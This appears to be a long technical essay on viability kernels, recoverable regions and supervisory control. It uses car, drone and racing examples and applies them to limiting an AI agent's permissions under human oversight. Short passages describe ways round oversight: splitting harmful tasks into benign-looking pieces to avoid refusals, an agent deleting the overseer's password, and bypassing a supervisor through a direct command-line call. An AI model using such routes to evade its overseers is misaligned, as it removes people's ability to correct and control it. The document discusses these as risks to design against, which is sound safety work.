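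Giving the two tools to different agents doesn't solve the problem, because the overseer still has to account for everything the agents can do together. A deployer can't count on the agents to refuse, either. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) cites experiments in which language models refused 88.3% to 96.4% of complete harmful tasks. When the experimenters split the tasks into pieces that each looked benign and gave them to separate sessions, the models refused only 5.5% to 16.6%.

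Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" is a practical rule for combined grants. Until models can reliably detect hidden instructions in what they read, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. The rule targets attacks through the agent's inputs, so it doesn't cover every bad combination. An agent that reads only trusted text could have both the editing tool and the rotation tool without breaking the rule.

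Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *AI Space Physics*, argue that a new tool needs review even if the agent hasn't used it. In their example, an agent installs a payment connector and obtains a credential for deploying software but makes no outside call. The agent can now do more, but a log of its effects on the outside world would not show the change. The growth rule also requires review in this case, because the recoverable region can shrink as soon as the permission takes effect.

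They also suggest that a deployer should let scope grow no faster than the capacity to review it, and they model unreviewed work as a queue:

backlog tomorrow = max(0, backlog today + new items − items reviewed).

Suppose a team can review 40 calls a day, and a wider scope raises the number of calls from 30 to 50 a day. The backlog then grows by 10 calls a day and reaches 80 calls, or two days of work, after eight days. If the agent doesn't have to wait for each review, a call made at that point is checked two days later, even though the policy was to check after every call. In the backup example, that delay would reduce the number of recoverable states from one to none.

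### When the rule gives the wrong answer

The proof that cutting back the agent's scope is safe assumes that the overseer can carry out its plan alone. Suppose an agent is halfway through converting a database, and only the agent's tool can finish or reverse the conversion. If the overseer withdraws the tool, the database stays half-converted. The deployer should either give the overseer the same tool or treat the half-converted state as unrecoverable from the start.

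Halting can cause a different problem. The nesting result covers a narrower scope only if everything the agent can do under that scope was already possible under the wider one. Suppose an agent can always make a drone hover. Switching the agent off may stop the motors, which was never one of its permitted actions. Baheri and Wei assume that halting is safe whenever no irreversible harm has occurred. Where that is doubtful, the deployer should include a sudden halt and its effects among the agent's possible actions when calculating the recoverable region.

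The agent may also be able to weaken the overseer. It already can in the backup example, because an overseer without a backup can't restore broken data. The calculation accounts for this because the state includes whether the backup exists. Now suppose a new permission lets the agent change access rights, and the agent removes the overseer's password. If the overseer's powers are fixed in the model, the calculated region is too large, and withdrawing the permission afterwards doesn't restore the password.

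The guarantee also fails if the agent can do things the model doesn't include. Fisac and colleagues aimed a fan at their drone, creating a disturbance that the drone had not encountered before and the model didn't include. Such a disturbance can crash a drone even if its controller is designed for the worst case in the model. They added a check that compared the model's predictions with what the drone experienced. The check detected the mismatch and kept the drone out of the region where the model had become unreliable.

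An approved list of tools can allow a software agent to do much more than it appears to. Franco and Gershenson show that if the list includes an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, an agent can pass it a dangerous program as data while requesting only approved tools. They also prove that no algorithm can decide, for every agent with such general tools, whether it will run a dangerous program. If memory, program size and running time have fixed limits, the question becomes decidable, but in general it is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient method for problems of that class.

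In the game, the overseer prepares for every permitted action, so nobody has to predict what the agent will do. But if the agent has an interpreter, A(s) has to include everything the sandbox lets a program do, which may make the recoverable region very small. If nobody knows the system well enough to write down A(s) and the effects of its actions, the deployer has to learn the region's limits from experience, which requires other methods.

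### Supervisory control

Ramadge and Wonham developed a closely related theory in the 1980s for systems that change state through discrete events. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) explains that the theory divides events into *controllable* ones, which a supervisor can disable, and *uncontrollable* ones, which it can't. For a team that releases software, starting a release might be controllable and an unexpected incident uncontrollable.

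When an overseer lets an agent act without asking, a controllable event in effect becomes uncontrollable, because the overseer can no longer refuse it. No uncontrollable event may lead out of a safe set of states. Adding such events makes this condition harder to satisfy, so the largest safe set can only shrink or stay the same, as in the nesting result.

Ramadge and Wonham's theory also requires the system to be *nonblocking*, meaning that it can reach a *marked* state, such as a finished task, from every state it can enter. The supervisor should ensure this while restricting the system no more than necessary, as *Supervisory control synthesis for multilevel DES with local buses* (2025) sets out. Repeatedly removing the states that block or that an uncontrollable event can make unsafe produces such a supervisor, as in *Compositional and Abstraction-Based Approach for Synthesis of Edit Functions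 for Opacity Enforcement* (2019).

Nonblocking is a weaker property than recoverability. It requires only that some sequence of events leads to a marked state, and that sequence may depend on the agent's help. Suppose the marked state is home and only the agent can restore broken data. When the data is broken, home is still reachable, so the system is nonblocking. But the overseer can't guarantee a return, so the state with broken data isn't in the recoverable region.

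Reducing the scope can also destroy the nonblocking property, because it may remove the only event that leads to a marked state. In *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, Gu and Zhu (2026) apply the theory to language-model agents and point out that a supervisor can stay safe by refusing every proposal, but then the task may never finish. They therefore also count handing the task to a human as finishing it.

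Unlike the overseer in the backup example, who can restore data, a standard supervisor can refuse events but can't make repairs. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024) brings the supervisor closer to that overseer by letting it force certain events. It proves that combining behaviours such a supervisor can enforce gives another behaviour it can enforce, so there is a largest enforceable behaviour, just as there is a largest viable set.

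Gu and Zhu consider an agent that releases software. If nobody can refuse any step after a release has begun, the release may go live even though an incident has since frozen all releases. They find that safety requires a later step that the supervisor can still refuse, and they provide one by splitting the release into two phases. A deployer could therefore let an agent begin releases without asking permission, as long as the supervisor can still refuse the second phase.

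Their method can also enforce a review frequency. It represents an approval as a mark that an action uses up, so the number of actions can never exceed the number of approvals. In the backup example, the deployer could give the agent one mark, have every edit or rotation use it, and return it only after the overseer has checked the state and made any needed repairs. A slow overseer would delay the agent, but the agent could never make two calls between checks.

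These guarantees apply to the real system only if the model matches it, and Gu and Zhu give examples of how each of their assumptions can fail. The model may begin with an approval that no human gave. The software that interprets the agent's requests may treat deleting a production database as deleting a test copy. The list of forbidden states may omit a leaked password, or the agent may bypass the supervisor by calling the release service directly from a command line. An incident may freeze releases, but the supervisor will keep admitting them if nobody reports it.

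## How is a viability kernel computed on a grid, and can the result be relied on?

The deletion procedure worked for the database team because its system had only seven states. The car has infinitely many, since its distance and speed can take any value, and so does any agent's environment that includes quantities such as temperature or server load. A computer can check only finitely many states, so it has to use a grid of sample states and round other states to them. Depending on how the program rounds, it can classify doomed states as viable or viable states as doomed.

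### Saint-Pierre's algorithm

The mathematician Patrick Saint-Pierre published the standard method in *Approximation of the viability kernel* (1994). Kittel and colleagues set it out in steps that amount to the following:

1. Choose a bounded constraint set K.
2. Lay a grid over K so that every state lies within a distance h of some grid point.
3. Choose a time step Δt and a finite list of controls. From a grid point x, the control u takes the system approximately to the landing point x + f(x, u)Δt.
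4. Enlarge the dynamics by counting as a successor of x every grid point within h + (Ml/2)Δt² of a landing point.
5. Run the deletion procedure on the grid points, using these successors, until a pass deletes nothing.

Landing points rarely fall exactly on grid points, so without the enlargement the first pass would delete almost every grid point. The term h prevents this, because some grid point is always within distance h of a landing point.

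The other term covers the error from treating the velocity as constant during a step. M is the largest speed in K, and l is the *Lipschitz constant*, so the velocities at two states differ by at most l times the distance between the states. At time t into the step, the state has moved by at most Mt, so its velocity has changed by at most lMt. Integrating this bound over the step gives an error of at most (Ml/2)Δt².

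### The car on thirty grid points

A very coarse grid for the car could use distances of 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 and 75 m from the wall and speeds of 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 m/s. The time step is one second, and the driver can either brake fully or hold the current speed. In one second of full braking from speed v, the car loses 5 m/s and covers v − 2.5 m. This formula is exact, so the enlargement only has to cover rounding. The speed always lands on the grid, but rounding can change the distance by up to 7.5 m, half the grid spacing.

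The first pass deletes two states, 0 m at 15 m/s and 0 m at 20 m/s. Even with full braking, the car would end up 12.5 m or 17.5 m past the wall, too far to round back to 0 m. The second pass deletes 15 m at 20 m/s. Braking from there takes the car 2.5 m past the wall at 15 m/s, which rounds to 0 m at 15 m/s, a state the first pass deleted. The third pass deletes nothing, and 27 states remain.

From four of the 27 states, the real car can't stop before the wall. One is the earlier example, 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s. On the grid, the first second of braking takes the car to 12.5 m, which rounds up to 15 m. The next takes it to 2.5 m, which rounds down to 0 m. In the last two seconds it travels another 7.5 m and 2.5 m, and both times rounding puts it back at the wall. Over the four seconds, rounding adds a net 10 m to the car's stopping room, which is exactly how much more the real car would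 need.

### What the convergence theorem promises

The 1994 theorem assumes that the constraint set K is closed and bounded, and that the dynamics F are a Marchaud map, as in the viability theorem, and also Lipschitz. Under these conditions, and with a suitable discretisation, the kernels of the discrete-time system converge to the true kernel as the steps shrink. In *An Algorithm for Viability Kernels in Hoelderian Case*, Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre (1993) proved convergence for a wider class of systems, whose velocities may vary more sharply between nearby states.

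*A Convergent Approximation of the Pareto Optimal Set* (Guigue, 2012) restates the conditions for the version with a grid. The time step Δt must shrink to zero, and the grid spacing h must shrink faster, so that h/Δt also goes to zero. In the car example, shortening the time step without also refining the distances makes the answer worse. If the distances stay 15 m apart while the time step drops to a quarter of a second, with speeds 1.25 m/s apart, a car braking from 20 m/s covers only 4.8 m in a step, and rounding can put it back where it started. The car can therefore "stop" without moving, so the algorithm deletes nothing and classifies a car touching the wall at 20 m/s as viable.

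Guigue uses a larger enlargement, 2h + lhΔt + lMΔt², and also widens the constraint set by h. With these changes, the program never deletes a grid point within h of a viable state. Such a state can move to another viable state, which also has a grid point within h of it, and the enlargement is big enough to link the two grid points. The result is an *outer approximation*, a computed set that contains the true one and may include states that are not viable. An *inner approximation* lies inside the true set.

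Convergence means that a fine enough grid will exclude any particular doomed state. The theorem doesn't establish whether the current grid is fine enough, so membership in the computed set doesn't prove that a state is viable. Exclusion from an outer approximation does prove that a state is doomed, which can justify refusing a grant. The growth rule requires proof of membership, which an outer approximation can't provide, so a deployer needs an inner approximation of the recoverable region under the wider scope to justify making a grant.

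A computed capture basin can also contain false members. Kittel and colleagues compute capture basins by running the adding procedure on the grid points. This uses the same enlarged dynamics, so it can add false members even though the basin grows from the inside and they describe the result as an approximation from the interior. Suppose the target is standing still at the garage door, and distances on the coarse grid are measured to the door. A car passing the door at 5 m/s stops 2.5 m beyond it and can't reverse, so it never reaches the target. The algorithm rounds the 2.5 m away and wrongly adds the state to the basin.

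*Pareto optimal multi-robot motion planning* (Zhao and Zhu, 2018) uses Guigue's enlargement to plan how a team of robots can reach their goals quickly without colliding. The plans also converge as the grid gets finer, again provided its spacing shrinks faster than the time step.

### Rounding as an opponent

For the car, we can get an inner approximation by always rounding against the driver. After each second, we move the car to the next grid point nearer the wall, unless it is already on a grid point. The real car is then at least as far away as the one on the grid, and extra distance never makes stopping harder. The table shows the closest grid distance that each method accepts:

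| Speed | True stopping distance | Rounding within 7.5 m either way | Rounding towards the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 0 m | 15 m |
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 0 m | 30 m |
| 15 m/s | 22.5 m | 15 m | 45 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 30 m | 75 m |

On this grid, the inner approximation has 19 states, the true kernel has 23, and the outer approximation has 27. Every state in the inner approximation is safe, but the approximation leaves out the state at 60 m and 20 m/s, from which the car could stop with 20 m to spare.

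Most systems have no single direction that is always worse. Liniger and Lygeros therefore treat the rounding error as an opponent in a game, like the agent in the guaranteed kernel. Suppose the real state is within r of a grid point in every coordinate, and one step of the dynamics multiplies differences between states by at most L. After the step, the real state is within Lr of where the grid point would have gone. They let the opponent shift the state by up to Lr after each step, and compute the *discriminating kernel*, the set of states from which the controller can keep the system within its constraints whatever the shifts. From any state in the cell around a grid point in this kernel, some control takes the system into the cell of another such point.

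A computer also has to replace the opponent's infinitely many shifts with a finite sample, which can invalidate the guarantee. Liniger and Lygeros give an example in which the controller can answer every sampled shift but not one that lies between two samples. Their modified algorithm computes a box of shifts around each sample that lead to the same grid point, and keeps a state only if the boxes together cover every possible shift. A program that tries only a sample of an AI agent's permitted actions likewise underestimates what the agent can do, and may compute a recoverable region that is too large.

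### A test on a race track

Liniger and Lygeros tried both kinds of kernel on radio-controlled cars about 10 cm long, on a track 37 cm wide. Their planner represents a car by its position, its heading and one of 129 combinations of speed and turning rate. It plans three combinations ahead, holding each for 0.16 seconds, and chooses the path that makes the most progress. A path can stay on the track throughout this period but end with the car going too fast for the next corner. Restricting the planner to paths that stay in the kernel prevents this, as far as the planner's model is correct. The kernel calculation also rejects any control that would take the car off the track and back on within a single step, which a check at the end of the step would miss.

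Each planner's simulation ran for 10,000 time steps, or 200 seconds of driving. The coarse grid had 66 million points, 4 cm apart in position, and the fine one had 157 million, 3 cm apart.

| Kernel | Grid | Mean lap | Steps outside track limits | Time to compute the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8.77 s | 10 | – |
| Saint-Pierre's | coarse | 8.57 s | 0 | 5 hours |
| Saint-Pierre's | fine | 8.39 s | 3 | 12 hours |
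| Discriminating | coarse | 8.60 s | 1 | 44 hours |
| Discriminating | fine | 8.41 s | 6 | 110 hours |

Both kernels made the cars faster and cut the median planning time from 44 milliseconds to about one, because the planner had far fewer paths to examine. The cars were almost as fast with the discriminating kernel as with the other one, but the discriminating kernel took about nine times as long to compute.

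The discriminating kernel didn't reduce the number of violations, though. On the real track, with the coarse grid, the cars broke the limits 46 times with it and 42 times with Saint-Pierre's kernel. Liniger and Lygeros describe the driving with the discriminating kernel as safer because the car braked earlier before corners, but the counts are too close to show a benefit. They attribute the violations mainly to differences between the model and the car, whereas the discriminating kernel protects only against rounding errors within the model.

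They partly allowed for this by keeping the planned path 1.5 cm from the edge of the track. If a car left the kernel anyway, the planner treated it as being in the nearest viable neighbouring cell, or made an emergency stop if there was none. An overseer relying on a computed region needs a similar fallback for when the system turns out to be outside it.

The discriminating kernel can also be so conservative that it is useless. When Liniger and Lygeros placed obstacles in difficult positions on the simulated track, the kernel came out empty, even though the planner with Saint-Pierre's kernel drove round them successfully. They attribute this to the coarse grid and to the planner's model, which doesn't allow stopping. With easier obstacle positions, both planners got through, with lap times of 9.07 seconds for Saint-Pierre's kernel and 9.27 seconds for the discriminating kernel. A safe course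 may therefore exist even when the inner approximation is empty. A deployer who gets an empty approximation for a proposed grant may need a finer grid or an overseer that can halt the system, rather than a narrower scope.

### Can the inner and outer sets always meet?

Computing both an inner and an outer approximation shows how many states remain undecided. Monnet, Ninin and Jaulin do this in *Computing an Inner and an Outer Approximation of the Viability Kernel* with interval analysis, which calculates with ranges of numbers instead of single values so that the result accounts for rounding. Every state in the inner set is viable, and no state outside the outer set is. On the car's coarse grid, eight states lie between the two sets, and a finer calculation would have to settle them.

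Finer calculations cannot always settle whether a state is in the viability kernel. Collins (2007), in *Optimal Semicomputable Approximations to Reachable and Invariant Sets*, proves that for systems that move in steps, the kernel is *upper-semicomputable*, which means that a program can produce outer approximations that converge to it. If a state is outside the kernel, every course from it leaves the constraint set after finitely many steps, and a long and precise enough calculation can confirm this. But, as Aubin noted, no finite calculation can follow a course forever. Collins also defines an inner approximation that a program can converge to from inside, and proves that it is optimal, but it may be smaller than the kernel.

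Liniger and Lygeros's discriminating kernel can't converge to the viability kernel for every system that meets their assumptions, although they state that it does as the grid gets finer. It did come closer in the racing study, where Saint-Pierre's kernel held about 35% of the grid points at every resolution. Aubin's example with the Cantor set is a counterexample. Each step in it triples the effect of any earlier shift, so an opponent can eventually force the point into the middle third, however small the allowed shifts are. From there the point has to leave the interval. The discriminating kernel is therefore empty at every resolution, even though the viability kernel is not.

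The reverse is true of the *reachable set*, which contains the states a system can reach from a given start. A program can approximate this set ever more closely from inside, because the system takes only finite time to get to any state it can reach. But proving that an agent can't reach a forbidden state requires an outer approximation. Collins shows in *On the Computability of Reachable and Invariant Sets* that a program can approximate the reachable set ever more closely from outside only if that set equals the *chain-reachable set*, which contains the states the system could reach if arbitrarily small jumps were allowed along the way.

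### Unbounded quantities and uneven speeds

Saint-Pierre's algorithm needs a bounded grid, but some quantities, such as economic output, have no natural ceiling. Kittel and colleagues replace each such variable x with

y = x/(x_mid + x),

which rises from 0 towards 1 as x grows from 0 towards infinity. The user chooses x_mid, the value that lands at y = 1/2, to suit the range that matters most. In their model of the climate and the economy, x_mid for output is the world's present yearly production, about $70 trillion. If the grid points are 0.01 apart in y, the first step up from there covers about $2.9 trillion. The step from 0.98 to 0.99 runs from $3,430 trillion to $6,930 trillion, so the calculation can't distinguish between very different economies in that range.

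Another difficulty arises when a system moves quickly in some states and slowly in others. A time step short enough for the fast states may leave the slow ones so close to where they began that rounding puts them back, as happened to the car with the quarter-second step. Kittel and colleagues divide the velocity F by its own size plus a small constant ε:

F/(‖F‖ + ε).

The system then moves at a speed of about 1 everywhere except near points where it would come to rest. It follows the same paths as before, but at different speeds. The viability kernel and the capture basins stay the same because their definitions don't depend on how long the system takes to follow a path. The change doesn't help if one variable is much slower than another in the same state, because it doesn't alter the direction of motion.

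### The same calculation with a margin attached

Saint-Pierre's algorithm gives a yes or no for each grid point. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* gives a number instead. Let V₀(x) be the margin in state x, positive in acceptable states and negative in unacceptable ones. For the car, the margin can be its distance from the wall. The value V(x) is the smallest margin that occurs on the way if the controller does as well as possible:

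V(x) = max over controls of the minimum over time of V₀(x(t)).

The viability kernel is the set of states where V is at least zero. For the car, V = d − v²/10, its distance from the wall once it has stopped under full braking. At 20 m/s, V is 20 m for a car that starts 60 m away and −10 m for one that starts 30 m away.

Tonkens, Toofanian and colleagues (2023), in *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, give the equation behind this method and the rule for solving it on a grid. The program starts with V = V₀ and repeatedly applies the update

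V(x) ← V(x) + Δ · min{0, max over u of ∇V(x)·f(x, u)}.

Here Δ is a time step and ∇V·f is the rate at which V changes along the motion. If some control can keep V from falling, the value stays the same. Otherwise the program lowers it by the smallest amount the controller can achieve. Values never rise, so a state whose value drops below zero is permanently excluded from the kernel, like a deleted grid point. For the car's final V, the rate is −v − uv/5, which is zero under full braking (u = −5), so further updates leave V unchanged. To find the guaranteed kernel, the program uses the agent's worst action at each update, followed by the overseer's best response.

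A shield can use the value to tell how close the system is to the edge of the kernel, and the value's slope to find which actions lead away from the edge. But rounding is still a problem. Tonkens and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only at the grid points unless the calculation also includes a disturbance proportional to the grid spacing, similar to the one in Liniger and Lygeros's calculation.

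Their simulations show how much grid spacing matters. In a cruise-control problem with two state variables, a filter that used only the distance to the obstacle let 14 of 100 test runs fail. After they corrected its values on a fine grid, none failed. They also tested a quadcopter with four state variables, using two controllers that would always have crashed without a filter. With values computed over the whole of a coarser grid, 2.0% and 2.4% of the runs were still unsafe.

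For a quadcopter with six variables, the figures were 6.1% and 16.2%, although a method that recalculated only the states near the edge of the safe set did better. Tonkens and colleagues suspect that the grid was too coarse, but a finer grid takes much more computation. A grid with 30 points per variable has 900 points for two variables, 810,000 for four and 729 million for six.

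## What can be computed when a grid is too large?

With 100 cells per variable, a system with four variables needs 100⁴ = 10⁸ cells, and one with eight needs 10¹⁶. A computer that checks a billion cells per second can make one pass over the four-variable grid in a tenth of a second, but one pass over the eight-variable grid takes about 116 days, and the deletion procedure may need many passes. In *DeepReach*, Bansal and Tomlin (2020) put the practical limit of grid methods at about five variables, well short of the twelve in a standard model of a small drone. Some researchers had reached seven with a very coarse grid, but numerical errors built up quickly.

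Methods for larger systems assume the system has special structure or give up part of the guarantee. Granting an agent more autonomy still requires an inner approximation of the recoverable region, which not every method provides.

### Learning the boundary

A grid stores every cell, although a formula for the kernel's boundary would be enough. Deffuant, Chapel and Martin (2007), in *Approximating Viability Kernels With Support Vector Machines*, look for such a formula. They repeatedly use a *support vector machine*, a program that learns a boundary between two classes of examples, to approximate the kernel. After each pass of Saint-Pierre's deletion procedure, the program learns a function

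f(x) = Σ wᵢyᵢk(xᵢ, x) + b.

Here yᵢ is +1 if the pass kept grid point xᵢ and −1 if it removed it, k measures how close two states are, and training sets the weights wᵢ and the constant b. Most weights are zero, so the formula is short. A controller can also follow the slope of f to find an action that keeps the system inside the set, without trying every action.

Training still requires labelled grid points, and their number grows exponentially with the number of variables. Chapel and Deffuant (2006), in *SVM Viability Controller Active Learning*, reduced the number of labels needed by labelling only points near the current boundary. For a model of a growing population with two variables, they needed at most 234 of 2,601 grid points. With four variables, they needed 51,370 of 194,481, though two of the four variables never changed, which made the test easier. They estimate that the saving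 is about the same as having one fewer variable.

*Inner and Outer Capture Basin Approximation with Support Vector Machines* (Chapel and Deffuant, 2011) gives a version that approximates the capture basin from inside. Suppose every state is within h of a grid point, and one step multiplies the distance between two states by at most μ. The program adds a grid point only if some action takes the system at least μh inside the boundary of the set built so far, so every state within h of that point can reach the set too. The proof also requires every state inside the learned boundary to be within h of an accepted grid point. Chapel and Deffuant could usually find settings that achieved this, but training doesn't guarantee it, so someone has to check the boundary before relying on it.

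### Linear systems

A system is linear if its dynamics have the form x′ = Ax + Bu, where A and B are fixed matrices. Suppose its constraint set and its set of controls are both convex, meaning that each contains every weighted average of its members. If one sequence of controls keeps the system within its constraints starting from x₁, and another does so starting from x₂, then any weighted average of the two sequences does so starting from the same weighted average of x₁ and x₂. A program that has found a few viable states can therefore add every state between them without further checks.

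*A sampling-based approach to scalable constraint satisfaction in linear sampled-data systems* (Kaynama, Gillula and Tomlin, 2014) describes a program that builds an inner approximation of the set of viable states. The program starts from a viable state, picks a random direction and finds where a ray in that direction leaves the constraint set. It repeatedly halves the interval between these two points to find the furthest state along the ray that it can show to be viable. Each state found this way becomes a corner of the approximation, which is a polytope (a solid with flat faces). The program also shrinks the constraint set slightly to allow for simulation errors and for movement between control updates.

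They tested it on a 12-variable model of a quadcopter that had to stay between 1 and 7 m above the ground and fly no faster than 5 m/s. Each corner took about three seconds to compute, so their largest polytope, with 3,000 corners, would take about two and a half hours. A grid with 100 cells per variable would have 10²⁴ cells. They also computed an outer polytope, at about five seconds per face, which puts an upper bound on how much the inner one can have missed.

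The result covers only two seconds of flight, and the model is accurate only near hover. As with the car, a test that short can miss a crash that is already unavoidable but happens later.

Extra variables also make the polytope less accurate. Part of the volume it misses is fixed and comes mainly from shrinking the constraint set. The rest falls in proportion to N^(−2/(n−1)), where N is the number of corners and n is the number of variables. Halving that part takes twice as many corners with three variables, but about 45 times as many with twelve. Kaynama and colleagues show that no other method that samples the boundary can converge at a faster rate.

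Earlier programs computed with whole polytopes, and the number of corners grows at every step. An ellipsoid takes much less memory, since 90 numbers describe one in 12 dimensions, but a single ellipsoid can fit the set poorly. Kaynama and colleagues cite a 2012 method that approximates the kernel from inside with many ellipsoids, and one by Maidens and others (2013) that describes sets by their furthest points in chosen directions. An ellipsoidal method that also allowed for the time between control updates lost accuracy rapidly over longer horizons.

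Another option is to split the system into parts, as *A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel* does. At 100 cells per variable, two grids of four variables have 2×10⁸ cells in total, versus 10¹⁶ for one grid of eight. If one part affects the other, the calculation treats the first part's state as a worst-case disturbance to the second, much as the guaranteed kernel treats the agent. The resulting set lies inside the true kernel but may be far smaller.

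The averaging argument doesn't carry over to most software, because no state lies halfway between having a backup and not having one.

### Polynomials

Korda, Henrion and Jones (2013), in *Convex computation of the maximum controlled invariant set for polynomial control systems*, study systems whose dynamics and limits are polynomials, which need not be linear. For a system that moves in steps, we can understand their method through a polynomial v and a fixed number α between 0 and 1 that satisfy

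α·v(next state) ≤ v(current state)

for every state in the constraint set and every control. Suppose that x₀ is viable, and follow a course from it that stays in the constraint set. Applying the inequality t times gives v(x₀) ≥ αᵗv(xₜ). The constraint set is bounded, so v(xₜ) is bounded too, and the right-hand side approaches zero as t grows. So v(x₀) can't be negative, and every state where v is negative is doomed.

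To check the inequality at infinitely many states at once, a computer looks for a v that makes the difference between the two sides a sum of squares, which can never be negative. For example, suppose a number doubles at every step and must stay between −1 and 1. With v(x) = −x² and α = ½, the difference is −x² + 2x² = x², which is a square. Since v is negative everywhere except at 0, the number eventually leaves the allowed range from every starting point except 0. In general, the method also adds terms that confine the check to the constraint set.

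Standard convex optimisation finds the best polynomial of a given degree, and the sets these polynomials define converge to the kernel as the degree rises. A polynomial in 12 variables has 1,820 coefficients at degree 4 and 125,970 at degree 8. Both numbers are tiny compared with the number of points in a grid, but the matrices used in the optimisation also grow quickly.

These sets are outer approximations, so they can't justify a grant. Korda and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and suggest using their method alongside inner approximations. Sum-of-squares methods can also produce inner sets, but as Kaynama and colleagues explain, the optimisation is then not convex and a search can stop at a poor solution. Simplifying the problem to make it convex gives a more conservative set.

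### Barrier functions

A *control barrier function* h gives a direct way to prove that a set is viable. It is zero or positive only on acceptable states, and from each state in that set some control satisfies

h′ ≥ −c·h,

where h′ is the rate at which h changes and c is a positive constant. The closer h gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative. The set where h ≥ 0 is therefore viable and lies inside the kernel. A shield can use this condition to pick the permitted control closest to the one that the main controller wanted.

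For the car, h = d − v²/10 works, where d is the distance to the wall and v is now the speed. With c = 1 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the condition forbids acceleration 60 m from the wall, requires braking at 2.5 m/s² or more at 50 m, and requires full braking at 40 m. A shield that only checked whether the car was still in the kernel would do nothing until 40 m and then brake fully.

Finding h is the hard part. The distance d doesn't work as h, because it changes at the rate −v whatever the driver does at that moment. Tonkens and colleagues point out that most systems have no known formula that is both safe and not too cautious, so researchers increasingly train neural networks to approximate one. The guarantee applies to such a network only if the condition holds throughout its set.

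Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, trained a control barrier function from camera images for a robot arm that had to pick up an open bag without spilling it. People labelled the images as spilled or not spilled. The scores from a classifier trained on these labels change abruptly at the edge of failure, so nearly all actions get similar scores until it is almost too late. Nakamura and colleagues trained a smoother measure of the margin before failure and added examples of actions the robot's main controller would choose. The robot completed the task safely in 80% of trials, compared with 38% when it used a filter that switched abruptly to a backup controller. The method has no formal guarantee.

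### Neural value functions

A neural network can also estimate the value that Hamilton–Jacobi reachability assigns to each state, which avoids storing it for every grid point. Nakamura and colleagues build on an equation that Fisac and others introduced in 2019 for reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error:

V(s) = (1 − γ)V₀(s) + γ·min{V₀(s), max over actions of V(next state)}.

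V₀ is the margin in the current state, and γ is a discount factor just below 1. At γ = 1, the equation has many wrong solutions, including any constant lower than every margin. With γ below 1 and a bounded margin, the equation has only one solution, and repeated updates converge to it.

Discounting can make a state look safe even when failure is unavoidable, though. Suppose the margin is 1 until an unavoidable failure and −1 afterwards. At n steps before the failure, the equation gives V = 1 − 2γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, this is about 0.01 when the failure is 70 steps away, so the state counts as safe. Even a perfectly trained network would therefore produce a safe set that contains the kernel and some states outside it. The error disappears as γ approaches 1.

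DeepReach trains a neural network to satisfy the differential equation for the value. The network takes a state and a time and returns a value. Training penalises it for violating the equation at random states and times, so no precomputed solutions are needed. Only the values at the final time are known in advance, because there the value equals the current margin, so training begins at that time and works backwards. The equation involves the value's slopes, which Bansal and Tomlin's network can represent well because it is built from sine waves.

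The size of DeepReach's network depends on how complicated the value is rather than on the number of grid cells. DeepReach has been applied to a nine-variable problem of avoiding collisions between vehicles and a ten-variable problem of driving through a narrow passage. It can also account for an opponent's worst actions, as the guaranteed kernel requires.

*Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2024) proves that, under technical assumptions, the network's values converge everywhere to the true ones if its training error goes to zero. Real training stops before the error reaches zero, and the theorem doesn't establish whether the learned boundary then lies inside or outside the true one. The learned region may include doomed states in some places and exclude viable ones in others.

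### Favouring states with more viable actions

Reinforcement learning can also make a controller more cautious without computing a set. *Entropy regularisation* adds a bonus for spreading probability evenly over several actions. If a controller uses only viable actions, the bonus in each state is at most the logarithm of the number of viable actions there, which is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 for four actions and ln 3 ≈ 1.10 for three. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) found in *Viability of Future Actions* that the bonus therefore steers controllers towards states that leave many viable actions for later. These states have long lists in the regulation map.

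The kernel is usually unknown during training, so training penalizes failure instead of banning actions that leave the kernel. A large enough penalty provably makes the probability of each such action as small as one likes. The probability never reaches zero, because a controller trained with the bonus gives every action some chance. But always taking that controller's most likely action is safe if the penalty is large enough. A larger bonus requires a larger penalty.

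In one experiment, a pendulum was rewarded for leaning towards 40°, an angle its motor was too weak to hold. With a larger bonus, the pendulum stood more upright and withstood stronger random disturbances to its actions. A simulated one-legged robot also became more robust, but it hopped more slowly, and in some cases it learned to stand still. The evidence for this robustness is experimental, and the method doesn't show where the kernel's boundary lies.

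### Checking a learned set afterwards

However a program arrived at a set, we can test it by simulation. In *scenario sampling*, we draw N states at random from the set, simulate the controller from each and count the failures, k. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, prove that if

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i)·εⁱ(1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β,

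then with confidence 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of the set is unsafe. The sum is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if each simulation fails with probability ε. With no failures, it reduces to (1 − ε)^N. To certify that at most 0.1% of the set is unsafe, with β = 10⁻¹⁶, we need about 36,800 simulations without a failure. The number of variables doesn't appear in the formula.

*Conformal prediction* ranks simulations by how close each came to failure. A simulation from a new state drawn in the same way is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. So if 999 simulations all succeed, the next one has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, averaged over all the samples we might have drawn. Lin and Bansal prove that the usual form of conformal prediction reduces to scenario sampling, so the two methods give the same guarantee.

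One test used a set that DeepReach had learned for three vehicles, a system with nine variables. An earlier method, which allowed no failures in the sample, certified a volume of 0.56 as at least 99.999% safe. Allowing some failures raised the volume by 45%, to 0.81, but lowered the safety level to 99.974%, which makes the permitted unsafe fraction 26 times as large.

This kind of certificate is weaker than a proof because it covers most of the set without identifying the exceptions. The growth rule concerns the current state, which may be one of those exceptions. Even if we draw 10,000 starting states the same way as the sample, the 99.974% level allows a 93% chance that at least one is unsafe. A real system also doesn't visit states at random. An agent that works faster near its limits may spend most of its time where the learned boundary is least accurate.

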